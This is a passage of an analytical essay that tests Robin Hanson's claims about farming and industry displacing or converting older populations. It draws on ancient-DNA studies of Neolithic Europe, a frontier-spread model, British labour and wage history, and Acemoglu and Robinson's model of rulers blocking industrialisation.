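Koptekin and colleagues also compared more than fifty cultural traits across 16 settlements in Anatolia and the Aegean. Villages close to each other had similar cultures, but once they allowed for distance, villages with similar ancestry were no more alike culturally than others. A sample of 16 settlements could miss a weak connection, but the result fits the other evidence that people often learned from neighbours who were not their relatives. So outsiders could also take up farming, at least where it arrived slowly enough for them to learn it.

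### Whether the builders gained

A population's genes can survive even if the people who carry them live miserable lives. Hanson believes that farmers were sicker than foragers, worked harder at duller tasks and had less leisure, although they had more material comforts.

Skeletons are the main direct evidence. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and does not regrow, so hunger or illness at that age can leave permanent grooves in it. Children who eat badly or are often ill also tend to become shorter adults. Some infections leave marks on bone. Infections spread more easily in settled villages, because people lived close together, near their waste and often near their animals.

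Archaeologists excavated a large group of human remains from a single building at Bestansur, an early settlement in Iraqi Kurdistan. The University of Reading's *MENTICA contributes to major new ancient DNA research* reports that many of these people had suffered malnutrition and dietary stress early in life. Chemical analysis of the Wezmeh individual's bones suggests a diet rich in cereals and low in animal protein. Such a diet could contribute to these problems when harvests failed or children had little else to eat.

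Bestansur alone can't establish that farming made people less healthy. That would take a comparison with foragers from the same region, who may have gone hungry too. Damaged teeth are also hard to interpret, because a child who dies within days of catching an infection usually leaves unmarked bones, while a child who recovers may grow up with a groove in the enamel. A village with more damaged teeth might therefore have had more illness or more survivors. A large number of child graves is ambiguous too, because a fast-growing population has more children in it.

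Height is also hard to compare because it depends on genes as well as childhood health. Farmers in some region might have been shorter than the foragers before them because a shorter people had moved in. The comparison is most reliable where the population stayed much the same, and the DNA studies help to identify such places. It is reasonable to think that many early farmers had worse diets and more disease than their forager ancestors, but the skeletons from Bestansur are weak evidence for how many did, or how large the differences were.

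Even if farmers were less healthy than foragers, farming won because it produced much more food per square kilometre. The amount of food per person need not have risen. When a village produced more food, more of its children survived, and they ate the surplus. In Hanson's growth model, farmers' incomes stayed near subsistence and extra output mostly supported a larger population. Premise 2 of his argument, that a new way of life wins because it is more productive, can therefore be true of farming even if the typical farmer was worse off than the typical forager.

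### Why farmers could not go back

Population growth may also explain why people did not abandon farming when its drawbacks became clear. Hanson estimates that the population doubled about every thousand years during the farming era. That is around 2% per generation, or two extra people in a village of a hundred, which hardly anyone would notice. After three thousand years, though, there would be eight people for every one at the start. If foraging could feed only the original number, seven out of eight would have to leave or starve before the rest could return to it.

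A single family would have had trouble returning to foraging. Its neighbours had cleared the land and hunted much of the game, and few people still knew how to live entirely on wild food, so the family's best choice was to keep sowing. Families could make that choice sensibly in every generation and still end up with a life their ancestors would have refused if offered it all at once.

This explains well why people kept farming, but not why they started. The first cultivators were not trapped, because they were few and still had wild food around them. They probably planted because it helped them, perhaps by giving them stored grain for a bad winter or letting them stay near a favoured place. Most of the harm may have fallen on people born many centuries later, who had no say and most of whom would never have been born if their ancestors had remained foragers.

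Property and neighbours, as well as population, kept people farming. An epidemic that killed half a valley's farmers would have left more land for hunting, but the survivors would still have owned fields and herds, and neighbouring farmers would have outnumbered them. Some communities may well have gone back to foraging in the early centuries, when it was easier.

Most of the foragers who invented farming in the Fertile Crescent became farmers rather than dying out. They supplied most of the first farmers, and their descendants spread well beyond the region. They could make this change because a forager's child could learn to sow wheat or herd goats as well as anyone. But they eventually stopped foraging, and after enough generations their descendants could not have gone back to it even if they had wanted to.

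## Farmers and foragers in Europe

Europe's foragers had no part in inventing farming. They encountered it when farmers of Anatolian descent moved in among them, reaching the Balkans by about 6700 BCE and Denmark by about 3900 BCE. The farmers replaced most of the local ancestry in most of the regions between. Hundreds of ancient genomes make this the best-measured case of farmers displacing foragers who had not helped invent farming, and it is a much less comfortable precedent for humanity than the Fertile Crescent.

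### How DNA separates migration from copying

Archaeologists argued for decades about whether farmers had migrated into Europe or foragers had copied farming from their neighbours. DNA helps to decide between the two because Anatolian farmers and European foragers were genetically quite different. The first farmers in Germany would resemble Anatolians if farmers had migrated, but earlier local foragers if those foragers had copied farming. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, the debate shifted decisively towards migration after Bramanti and colleagues found large genetic differences between central Europe's foragers and its first farmers.

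Most European farmers had some ancestors from each group, so geneticists estimate which proportions of the two best fit each genome, as they did for the first farmers of Anatolia. Foragers in Spain, Luxembourg and Hungary differed genetically, which helps geneticists work out where the mixing happened. The length of the unbroken stretches of forager DNA helps them date it, as with Neanderthal DNA. Lipson, Szécsényi-Nagy and colleagues used these methods on 180 people who lived in Hungary, Germany and Spain between 6000 and 2200 BCE (*Parallel palaeogenomic transects reveal complex genetic history of early European farmers*, 2017).

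An ancestry share can't distinguish a forager who took up farming from one who had children with a farmer, because both pass on the same DNA. It also doesn't show why other foragers left so few descendants.

### Forager ancestry by region

The Spanish, German and Hungarian figures below are from Lipson and colleagues. The British figures are from *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann and colleagues, 2019), which compares 67 farmers with six earlier foragers. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) studies 112 people from the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany.

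| Region | Forager ancestry in early farmers | Forager ancestry later |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Close to zero in most people | Rose slowly, staying below the levels in Germany and Spain |
| Germany | 4–5% | About 17% |
| Spain | Lower than in later periods | About 23%, then 27% |
| Britain | About 26% | No rise |
| Rhine–Meuse wetlands | 37–100%, depending on the person | About 40–50% |

Nearly all the rest of the ancestry came from Anatolian farmers. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* estimates that the Anatolian share ranged from about 40% to 98% across 94 groups of early European farmers.

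Little of the forager ancestry in the British figure came from British foragers. Farming reached Britain around 4000 BCE, a thousand years after it reached the nearby continent, and the farmers who brought it already had forager ancestors from the mainland. They had only about 10% more forager ancestry than the early farmers of Iberia, to whom they were closely related. Brace and colleagues found recent mixing only in western Scotland, where two people from Raschoille Cave had forager ancestors roughly four generations back. In the rest of Britain, the foragers may have come close to extinction.

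Farmers also mixed with foragers on their way to Spain. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that one of the earliest Spanish farmers had forager ancestry closer to a forager from Hungary than to foragers from western Europe. Lipson and colleagues date the mixing in their five oldest Spanish farmers to about 5860 BCE, centuries before farming is thought to have begun in Spain. Later farmers there had more ancestry from western European foragers, so local foragers eventually joined them.

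The arrival of farmers in Denmark around 3900 BCE was part of the large change in ancestry that *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* documents west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. Denmark later went through at least one more such change, as the title of *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) indicates.

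Hungary has some of the best evidence of individual foragers among the first farmers. *Genome flux and stasis in a five millennium transect of European prehistory* describes a person from a very early farming context whose genome was that of a European forager. Lipson and colleagues add a second person from the same site, with about 80% forager ancestry, and someone elsewhere in Hungary who probably had one or two forager ancestors within the previous few generations. Such people may have been converts, spouses or visitors, but they were too few to have much effect on the ancestry of the early farming population as a whole.

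### The later rise of forager ancestry

Forager ancestry increased among farmers in Germany, Spain and Hungary long after farming had arrived. In Germany it rose from about 4.5% to 17%, which would have required people of wholly forager descent to contribute about 13% of the later farmers' ancestry. Foragers must still have been living nearby for farmers to mix with, so the early genomes alone make the foragers' fate look worse than it was.

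Some foragers kept their way of life long after farmers arrived. Lipson and colleagues studied four people from Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, who lived around 4000 BCE or later, well over a thousand years after the first farmers came to Germany. Three ate like farmers, and 40–50% of their ancestry came from foragers. The fourth lived by hunting, gathering and fishing but had about 27% farmer ancestry. In the terms of the argument, these foragers were first marginalised, and many of their descendants then converted or married into farming communities.

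*Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* gives foragers a much larger role. In its simulations, central European farmers at the end of the transition got only 8.6% of their ancestry from local foragers, but another 64.9% from other western European foragers whom the farmers had absorbed along the way. The 8.6% is compatible with the genomes, but the 64.9% is hard to reconcile with early German farmers having only 4–5% forager ancestry in total. The direct comparison of genomes seems more trustworthy, because the simulated total depends heavily on how often farmers absorb foragers at each step of their spread.

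Farming spread differently east of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* describes a gradual transition in the Baltic region, with little or no ancestry from incoming farmers, so foragers there seem to have taken up farming themselves.

### Three thousand years in the wetlands

Foragers also largely persisted in the delta and river valleys of the lower Rhine and Meuse. Farmers settled the fertile soils just to the south around 5500 BCE, but the wetlands were poorly suited to their kind of farming and rich in fish and game. People there added crops and livestock to a diet that still came mostly from the wild. More intensive farming appeared only around 3000 BCE, along with the ard, a simple plough.

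Their ancestry changed about as slowly as their economy. The earliest people in the study from this farming period lived between 4400 and 3800 BCE. They included a mother and daughter descended entirely from foragers, and others with well under half forager ancestry. The forager share then stayed at about 40–50% for about 1,500 years. Olalde and colleagues estimate that such high forager ancestry lasted three thousand years longer here than in most of Europe.

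Most of the farmer ancestry came from women. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men in the study had types common among foragers. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, and 50 of 71 people had types that probably came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues think that women from farming communities joined forager communities and perhaps brought knowledge of farming. The DNA can't show whether the women came by marriage or capture.

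Other farmers eventually displaced this population. Around 2500 BCE, a new population, which archaeologists call Bell Beaker after its pottery, formed in the region. Most of its ancestry came from descendants of herders from the eastern European steppe, and only 13–18% from the people of the lower Rhine and Meuse. When Bell Beaker people moved into Britain, they replaced 90–100% of the ancestry of the farmers there, who had earlier replaced the foragers.

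Both populations in Britain's later replacement were farmers, yet that replacement was at least as complete as the earlier one, in which farmers replaced foragers. Near-total replacement can therefore happen without anything like the step from foraging to farming, which weakens the case for treating replacement as evidence that a more productive way of life has won.

### The speed of the farming frontier

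Archaeologists estimate how fast farming spread by plotting the radiocarbon dates of early farming sites against their distance from where farming began. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, cite an average of 1.08 km a year from Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza and a range of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year from Pinhasi and colleagues.

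A simple equation shows how births and short moves could produce an advance of about that speed. Let *n* be the density of farmers at distance *x* from the origin and time *t*. Where land is plentiful, their numbers grow at a rate *r*, and growth stops when they reach a density *K*, the most that the land can support. They also move about at random. The diffusion coefficient *D* measures how far they go, so that after *t* years the average squared distance from where people started is 4*Dt*. Together, growth and movement give

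∂*n*/∂*t* = *D* ∂²*n*/∂*x*² + *rn*(1 − *n*/*K*)

At the leading edge there are so few farmers that *n*/*K* is almost zero. Suppose that their density there falls off with distance as e^(−λ(*x* − *vt*)), which describes a slope of steepness λ moving forward at speed *v*. Putting this into the equation gives *v* = *D*λ + *r*/λ. The lowest possible speed occurs when λ = √(*r*/*D*), and a population that starts from a limited area settles down to that speed:

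*v* = 2√(*rD*)

An *r* of 0.03 a year doubles a population in about 23 years, and a *D* of 15 square kilometres a year means a typical move of about 39 km in a 25-year generation. With these values, the square root of *rD* is about 0.67, and *v* is twice that, or about 1.3 km a year. At that speed, farming would cross 3,000 km in about 2,200 years. At the archaeological average of roughly 1 km a year, it would take about 3,000 years.

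Much of the difference comes from treating newborns as if they could immediately have children and start new farms. A standard correction for a delay of *T* years between generations divides the speed by 1 + *rT*/2. With *T* = 25, the divisor is 1.375 and the speed falls to about 0.98 km a year. Mountains, seas and cold northern soils would also have slowed farmers, while boats probably sped some along the Mediterranean coast.

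The close agreement supports the model less than it seems to, because nobody has measured how far prehistoric people moved. Researchers have had to use distances from recent pre-industrial populations or choose a value that gives the right speed. In their simplest model, LaPolice and colleagues assumed the same 3% growth and chose *D* to produce 1 km a year. By the formula above, that would require a *D* of about 8.3, just over half the value in the example.

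Still, the formula does not include *K*, the number of farmers the land can eventually support, so *K* has no effect on how fast the frontier moves. The speed depends on births and movement, and density matters once farmers and foragers are living on the same land.

### How often foragers took up farming

The speed of the frontier doesn't show how many foragers joined it. Earlier studies relied on speed alone, and their results were consistent with copying contributing anywhere from none to about 40% of that speed. LaPolice and colleagues therefore fitted a model to ancestry as well as speed.

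The simulation places individual people on a map of Europe, each with a position, an age, a chromosome and a way of life. Every year, people move a random distance, look for a mate within 10 km and may die. Farmers and foragers start with different genetic markers, so the program can track how much farmer ancestry each descendant has. A forager's chance of becoming a farmer in a given year is a learning rate, *f*, multiplied by the share of farmers among the people within 10 km. Once someone becomes a farmer, their children are farmers too.

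The team ran the simulation with different learning rates and compared the results with the genomes of 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. In the real genomes, farmer ancestry falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from a starting point near Ankara. A learning rate of about 0.001 a year matched this decline best. At that rate, only one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year at the frontier, where farmers were few. Behind the frontier, a forager surrounded by farmers had about a 0.1% chance of converting each year, or roughly 2.5% over a 25-year generation.

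Even this low rate had a visible effect on ancestry, because a few converts near the frontier could have many descendants. Those descendants had room to found new farms, and they carried forager DNA forward with the expansion. In the simulations, a learning rate above 0.003 a year left farmer ancestry below half across most of the map. A population could therefore get half its ancestry from foragers even if fewer than half the foragers had become farmers.

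Mixed couples could have produced the same pattern. If foragers never learned farming from their neighbours, the ancestry data would fit a history in which fewer than 3% of matings were between farmers and foragers. The genomes alone can't distinguish learning from intermarriage, so 0.001 is an upper limit for learning if there was also some intermarriage. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, an earlier model based on a type of mitochondrial DNA that was almost absent among foragers, also concludes that farming spread mainly by migration.

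The reported error range for the learning rate on the main map, 0.000998 to 0.001023, is far too narrow because it doesn't cover errors in the model's assumptions. Other maps, death rates and periods gave estimates from about 0.0007 to 0.0013, and the true uncertainty must be larger still, since all of these versions keep the rate of learning constant over time. But learning would have to be several times more common to overturn the main result, and the four to five percent in early German farmers gives little reason to expect that.

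### Births, density, disease and violence

Hanson's estimate that farming populations doubled every thousand years is consistent with a frontier population that doubles every 23 years if growth was fast only on new land. Once a valley was full, its population could grow only as fast as farming improved. Families on the frontier could keep having many surviving children because there was always more land ahead.

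Farmers need not have had a higher natural birth rate than foragers. LaPolice and colleagues simulated both groups with the same fertility but different maximum population densities, 0.064 people per square kilometre for foragers and 1.28 for farmers. A district of 1,000 square kilometres could then support 64 foragers or 1,280 farmers. At a tenth of their limit, the farmers number 128, twice as many people as foraging can feed. The simulated foragers then die at more than double their normal rate, while the farming population can still grow.

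Real farmers could have had that effect by clearing woodland, hunting game and occupying the best riverbanks, whether or not they meant any harm. *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* also uses a model in which farmers displace foragers through their higher density. Density seems the best-supported explanation, partly because it accounts for the exceptions. Forager ancestry lasted in wetlands where farming was less productive and wild food was plentiful, which gave farmers much less of an advantage. But displacement by crowding is an assumption of both models. A good fit shows that crowding could have been enough, but it doesn't rule out that something else killed many of the foragers.

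Foragers who had never been exposed to the infections of farming villages could have died of them in large numbers when farmers settled nearby. An epidemic would also help to explain why so few foragers left descendants in places such as Britain. But LaPolice and colleagues mention disease only as something that farming made worse for farmers, and the share of forager ancestry would be the same whether foragers died of infection or hunger. Without traces of the same infections in foragers who lived near farmers, the disease explanation remains a plausible guess.

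Hanson also credits farmers' advantage in war. The population densities support part of this, since a farming district might have had twenty times as many potential fighters as a foraging one. LaPolice and colleagues cite evidence of Neolithic conflict and acknowledge that farmers may have forced some foragers to change their way of life. But Neolithic conflict supports Hanson's claim only if farmers were fighting foragers, and farmers had plenty of reasons to fight one another.

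The long periods of coexistence also count against war as the main cause. Foragers and farmers lived side by side for centuries at the Iron Gates, a gorge on the Danube. In Scandinavia, people of full forager ancestry survived beside farmers until the early third millennium BCE. Men in the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse had only forager Y chromosomes, but a conquest by farmers should have left farmer Y chromosomes there, since conquerors commonly father children with local women. Farmers may still have driven foragers off the best land elsewhere, and a few raids a generation could do a lot of damage to a population of 64. But the European evidence does not yet show that war was needed, or how much it contributed.

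Hanson's other claim, that many new farmers were converted foragers, is true in some places and badly wrong in others. His rough guess of half is reasonable for the ancestry of people in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands and too low for the Baltic and central Anatolia. It is around ten times too high for the first farmers of Germany, and too high by an even larger factor for most of those in Hungary. In Britain, hardly any of the first farmers seem to have been local converts.

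His narrower claim, that foragers fared better in this transition than the Neanderthals had in theirs, is better supported. Forager ancestry of 17% in Germany and 27% in Spain is many times the Neanderthal share in people today, and much of it came from foragers who joined the farmers late.

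## Farmers in the countries that industrialised

Industry arose within farming societies, first in Britain, much as farming had arisen among foragers. British farmers therefore belonged to the society that created industry, whereas Europe's foragers had not created the farming that reached them. As a population, the farmers came through the change very well. Some groups in Britain lost badly, but those who kept farming were not the worst affected.

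### Britain between 1700 and 1900

Historians can estimate how many people farmed from wills and lists of dead people's goods, which often give an occupation. But farmers were 20 times more likely than labourers to leave such documents. A Cambridge team corrected for this with baptism registers, which cover every social class. *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024) gives the team's results for England and Wales. Farming occupied 64% of working men in 1601, 47% in 1701, 43% in 1761, 28% in 1851 and 11% in 1911.

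*The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) includes women and estimates output as well. Its figures for Great Britain set output in 1700 at 100.

| | 1700 | 1759 | 1801 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming's share of workers | 37.6% | 36.0% | 30.8% | 23.5% |
| Farm workers | 1.03 million | 1.19 million | 1.43 million | 1.54 million |
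| Total population | 6.4 million | 7.7 million | 10.7 million | 20.9 million |
| Farm output | 100 | 148 | 227 | 340 |
| Industrial output | 100 | 145 | 275 | 1,206 |

Farming's share of workers fell by more than a third in these 150 years, yet the number of farm workers rose by half. Output per worker also more than doubled, so farm output grew slightly more than the population, which tripled. British farming became a small part of a far larger economy because industry grew much faster, not because industry drove it out.

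The same figures give a rough estimate of how many people left farming. If the number of farm workers had grown as fast as the whole labour force, there would have been about 2.6 million of them in 1851, a million more than there were. Most of that million must have been working in mills, mines, shops and domestic service. This assumes that farming families grew as fast as other families, which can't be confirmed from national totals. The conclusion is safer over a longer period. In 1381, 78% of men worked in farming, so nearly every mill worker of 1851 must have had farmers among their ancestors. This was therefore a case of conversion, in which the farmers' descendants became the industrial population.

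The timing doesn't fit a simple contest between factories and farms. The share of men in farming fell by 17 percentage points in the seventeenth century, before there were any cotton mills. Shaw-Taylor finds that it then barely changed for about half a century from 1761, the period of the famous inventions, and was still 42% in 1813–20. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that it had fallen to 34.5% by 1801, but they had to guess how many general labourers worked on farms, using a ratio from 1522. The 1813–20 figure seems more reliable because it comes from nearly all of the 11,400 Anglican baptism registers.

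Much of the early decline was due to farmers' success. In England, a famine in 1597–98, when 64% of men farmed, killed between one and two percent of the population. In the 1690s, terrible weather led to famines that killed around a tenth of the people in Scotland and in France. England had the same weather and fewer than half its men in farming, but apparently nobody starved there. Because farmers could feed so many others, some of their children could do other work. Industry competed with farming for workers but was also its customer, because it needed the food farmers grew.

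### The handloom weavers

The new machines did most harm to people who already worked in manufacturing. In the 1770s, weaving cloth by hand paid about as well as farm labour or building work. Spinning machines then made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased the demand for weavers, and by the 1790s weavers were earning far more than before. In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2018), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that these high earnings helped to end the boom. An inventor could profit from a power loom only if it saved more in wages than it cost. Allen explains that because weavers were well paid, even rather inefficient looms were worth developing.

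A handloom weaver's pay came out of the difference between the price of yarn and the price of cloth, which power looms reduced by making cloth cheaper. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) reports that weavers' real earnings in Lancashire collapsed after peaking around 1800, while farm wages held steady and the wages of builders and cotton-mill workers rose. Handloom weavers made up 10% of Britain's male workforce in 1820, so the collapse was a disaster for a large part of the country.

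Many weavers kept weaving as their pay fell, because it was the trade they knew. Those who gave up often moved into other hand trades and lowered wages there too. Knitting stockings on a hand-powered frame was easy to learn, and by 1844 Britain had almost 50,000 such frames, worked mostly by very poor people. Pay in the industry recovered only when steam-powered factories replaced the frames.

Women who made lace at home fared no better. At the beginning of the nineteenth century, a lacemaker could make five meshes of plain net a minute, and lace cost 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines made 40,000 meshes a minute and the price had fallen 99.5%, to sixpence. The industry had grown, but the women who had made lace in their cottages no longer worked in it. The men who ran the machines had a trade union and high wages.

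The weavers partly fit Hanson's rule that people who keep to old methods lose their place, though they didn't keep to theirs out of stubbornness. The first factories had made weaving lucrative, so someone who learned the trade in 1795 had little reason to expect its collapse. A weaver's child could go into a mill, but a fifty-year-old weaver had much less chance of starting again. A population can therefore successfully adopt a new way of life over two or three generations while many of its members are ruined.

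### Engels' pause

Wages in general also lagged behind output for decades. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Real wages did not rise at all from 1800 to 1830, so people could spend most of a working life in the world's leading industrial economy without seeing a general pay rise. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. By 1900, the average worker could buy about two and a half times as much as in 1780.

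Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. If wages and output are measured in the same prices, labour's share of national income is the average wage divided by output per worker. Allen puts that share at about 60% in the late eighteenth century. A 12% rise in wages and a 46% rise in output per worker would reduce it to 60% × 1.12/1.46, or 46%. Allen himself estimates that it was around half by the middle of the nineteenth century, and that profits had risen from 20% of national income to over 40%.

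In his explanation, the new technology greatly increased the demand for machines and buildings, which raised profits. Savings came from people who owned property, so higher profits paid for more investment. Once there was enough capital to match the technology, wages began to rise along with output. If this is right, the pause in wage growth was part of how Britain industrialised, and later workers benefited from investment made at their grandparents' expense. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which used tariffs to keep grain expensive until 1846.

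Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but denies that labour's share of income changed much. Both can be true because workers don't buy only what they make. Suppose a mill worker learns to produce twice as much cloth, and the price of cloth halves. The cloth sells for the same total as before, so if the mill pays the same wage, the worker's share is unchanged. That wage now buys twice as much cloth but no more bread, so its buying power has grown less than the worker's output. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a good example of labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share.

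Allen had partly anticipated this objection. He also calculated labour's share using each year's own prices, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. This fall is modest, so his disagreement with Crafts is narrower than it first appears. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, goes further than Crafts, arguing that wages grew faster than output and that workers gained the most. Allen is not convinced by Clark's figures for either wages or output. On the evidence of Allen and Crafts, it is reasonable to believe that workers' living standards lagged for decades, but less certain that the gains they missed went to the owners of capital.

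### Landowners

Britain's landowners had the most to lose as farming's share of the economy shrank, but their position declined slowly. The real rent of land rose gently from 1760 until late in the nineteenth century, and rent's share of national income fell over that period only because other incomes grew faster. Most landowners were getting richer as they became less important, so this was a mild form of marginalisation.

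British landowners kept their political power for even longer. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, describe gradual concessions. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. But the House of Lords protected landed interests until the Liberal government that followed the election of 1906, and aristocrats remained strong in government well into the twentieth century. Many had also invested in trade, so they gained from industry.

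The humans in Hanson's em scenario, who live on their investments, might be glad to do as well as British landowners did. But the landowners had political power as well as wealth. They controlled Parliament when industrialisation began and could decide how quickly to make concessions.

### Japan after 1853

Japan adopted industry from abroad without falling under foreign rule. It had almost no overseas trade under the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government backed by great landowners. The shogunate had brought peace after a long period of civil war. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that it resisted economic change because change might have strengthened its rivals.

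Britain's overwhelming victory over China in the Opium War, which ended in 1842, showed Japan's rulers what industrial weapons could do. In 1853 an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay, and the United States and European powers then forced Japan to open its ports to trade. In response, the government began to industrialise the country. In 1868 its opponents overthrew it in the name of the emperor, in what is known as the Meiji Restoration, and continued to industrialise. The historian Philip Curtin thought the two sides were so alike that either would probably have followed similar policies.

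Japan's new government concentrated power in its own hands. In 1871 it abolished the domains of the great lords, who had been the main threat to central authority. It left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state. The constitution of 1889 followed Prussia's model, with an elected lower house, an upper house largely reserved for the elite and sweeping powers for the military. In 1905 Japan won a war against Russia.

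Japan did all this without coming close to Britain's level of industry. It needed only enough industry and a strong enough army to deter conquest. Acemoglu and Robinson use estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who set British industrial output per person in 1900 at 100. On this scale, Japan rose from 7 in 1860 to 20 in 1913, when Britain stood at 115. China fell from 4 to 3 over the same period.

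In the argument's terms, the Japanese were outsiders who converted to industry. Ordinary farmers' children went into the new factories, as in Britain, while the shogun and the great lords lost their positions. Japan had a working state, a fairly prosperous economy and more than a decade's warning from events in China, advantages that many colonised peoples lacked. Its success is good evidence that outsiders could take up industry, but not that most of them had the chance.

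### Why a ruler might block new technology

Some rulers tried to keep industry out, even though a richer country pays more tax. Acemoglu and Robinson explain this with a model in which new technology makes everyone richer but also makes the ruler easier to overthrow. The ruler may block the technology because nobody can be relied on to compensate a ruler who has lost power.

In the model, output per person is *A*, and the ruler takes a fixed share of it in tax. Adopting a new technology costs nothing and raises output to α*A*, where α is greater than 1. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The cost of replacing him varies by chance and can be negative if the challenger is much more competent. A new ruler always adopts the technology.

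Citizens therefore remove a ruler who has adopted the technology only if the cost of doing so is below zero. If he has blocked it, they will put up with a cost of up to α − 1, because that is what they gain from the technology (both are measured as fractions of *A*). The average cost of removing him is μ if he adopts and γμ if he blocks. So μ measures how secure he is, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that security he would lose by adopting. The cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of its average, which gives him these chances of keeping power:

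- if he adopts: ½ + μ
- if he blocks: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

A result above 1 counts as certainty, and one below 0 as no chance. His future income is proportional to output, so he adopts the technology if

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Suppose the technology raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and adopting it would halve the ruler's advantage (γ = 2). The two sides of the formula then give the value of each choice.

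| Ruler's security, μ | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

An insecure ruler adopts the technology because citizens will probably remove him if he doesn't. A completely secure ruler adopts it because he can collect the extra tax without risk. A ruler in between has power worth protecting and a real chance of losing it, so he blocks the technology.

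Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers are more likely to block the technology if they receive large incomes from the old economy, such as rents from land worked by serfs, and less likely if their workers are educated enough to make good use of industry. They also argue that a foreign enemy makes blocking riskier, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose the ruler in the middle row has an 88% chance of escaping invasion if he adopts the technology, but only 80% if he blocks it. Multiplying by these chances reduces the value of adopting to 0.68 and the value of blocking to 0.64, so he now adopts.

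### Austria and Russia

The Habsburg emperor Francis I came to the throne in 1792, during the French Revolution, and feared that factories would create a class of revolutionary workers. His government opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land. He refused permission for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria got its first steam line only after he died in 1835. His chief minister, Metternich, stayed in office and continued much the same policies until revolution broke out in 1848. The government then freed the peasants from their feudal obligations and began to promote industry.

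In Russia, Nicholas I (ruled 1825–1855) held back industry and railways for similar reasons. Officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would help them move around. Russia then lost the Crimean War to an alliance that included Britain and France, the leading industrial powers of Europe. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, decided that backward technology had left the country open to attack. He built railways on a large scale, introduced a Western legal system and freed the serfs.

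Blocking delayed industry by about half a century in Austria and three decades in Russia. It also worked for Francis and Nicholas, who chose it, since both ruled until they died. Their successors were left with weaker industry, as Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person show, again with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
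| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |

In 1800, Britain's industrial output per person was a little over twice Austria's and less than three times Russia's. By 1860 it was nearly six times Austria's and eight times Russia's. Both empires grew much faster after they stopped blocking industrialisation, and the gaps narrowed but did not close. A country could therefore resist industrialisation for decades and still adopt it later, provided that it remained independent.

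These figures can't show how much of the gap was due to blocking, because serfdom and poor schooling would have slowed industry even under a tsar who strongly supported it. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative, and its weakest point is that nobody measured how secure these rulers were. Prussia's landowners, for instance, distrusted railways and opposed factories in the east before 1848, then allied themselves with industrialists and accepted rapid growth. This fits the model if the alliance made them secure, which may well be true, but almost any country would fit if its rulers' security could be judged after the outcome was known.

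The direct evidence of motive is stronger, because officials in both empires gave fear of revolution as a reason for keeping industry out. The fear proved justified in Russia, where industrialisation brought unrest to the cities, the landed gentry declined steeply, and revolution followed in 1905. But a tsar who kept industry out risked losing wars to neighbouring countries.

Foreign competition made it hard for Russia to keep blocking industrialisation, and it may be as serious an obstacle to slowing AI. A ruler could forbid railways at home but could not stop Britain or France from building them. In Austria, though, the policy failed without a foreign defeat. Francis had kept railways out because he feared revolution, but revolution came anyway, when the empire had hardly begun to industrialise.

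## Peoples who met industrial states from outside

Japan could adopt industry on its own terms because it stayed independent. Most peoples whom Europeans colonised lost their independence first, and often their land too. The losses in Australia and on the plains of North America were enormous, though some of the worst came too early for industry to have caused them.

### Australia after 1788

Britain began to colonise Australia in 1788, when eleven ships known as the First Fleet brought convicts and their guards to what is now Sydney. The people already there lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and nobody counted them. In 1930 the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown estimated that they had originally numbered 250,000 to 300,000. Most of his evidence dated from the late nineteenth century, after decades of disease and violence. He thought the figure was too low, but later researchers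 often repeated it as the likely total.

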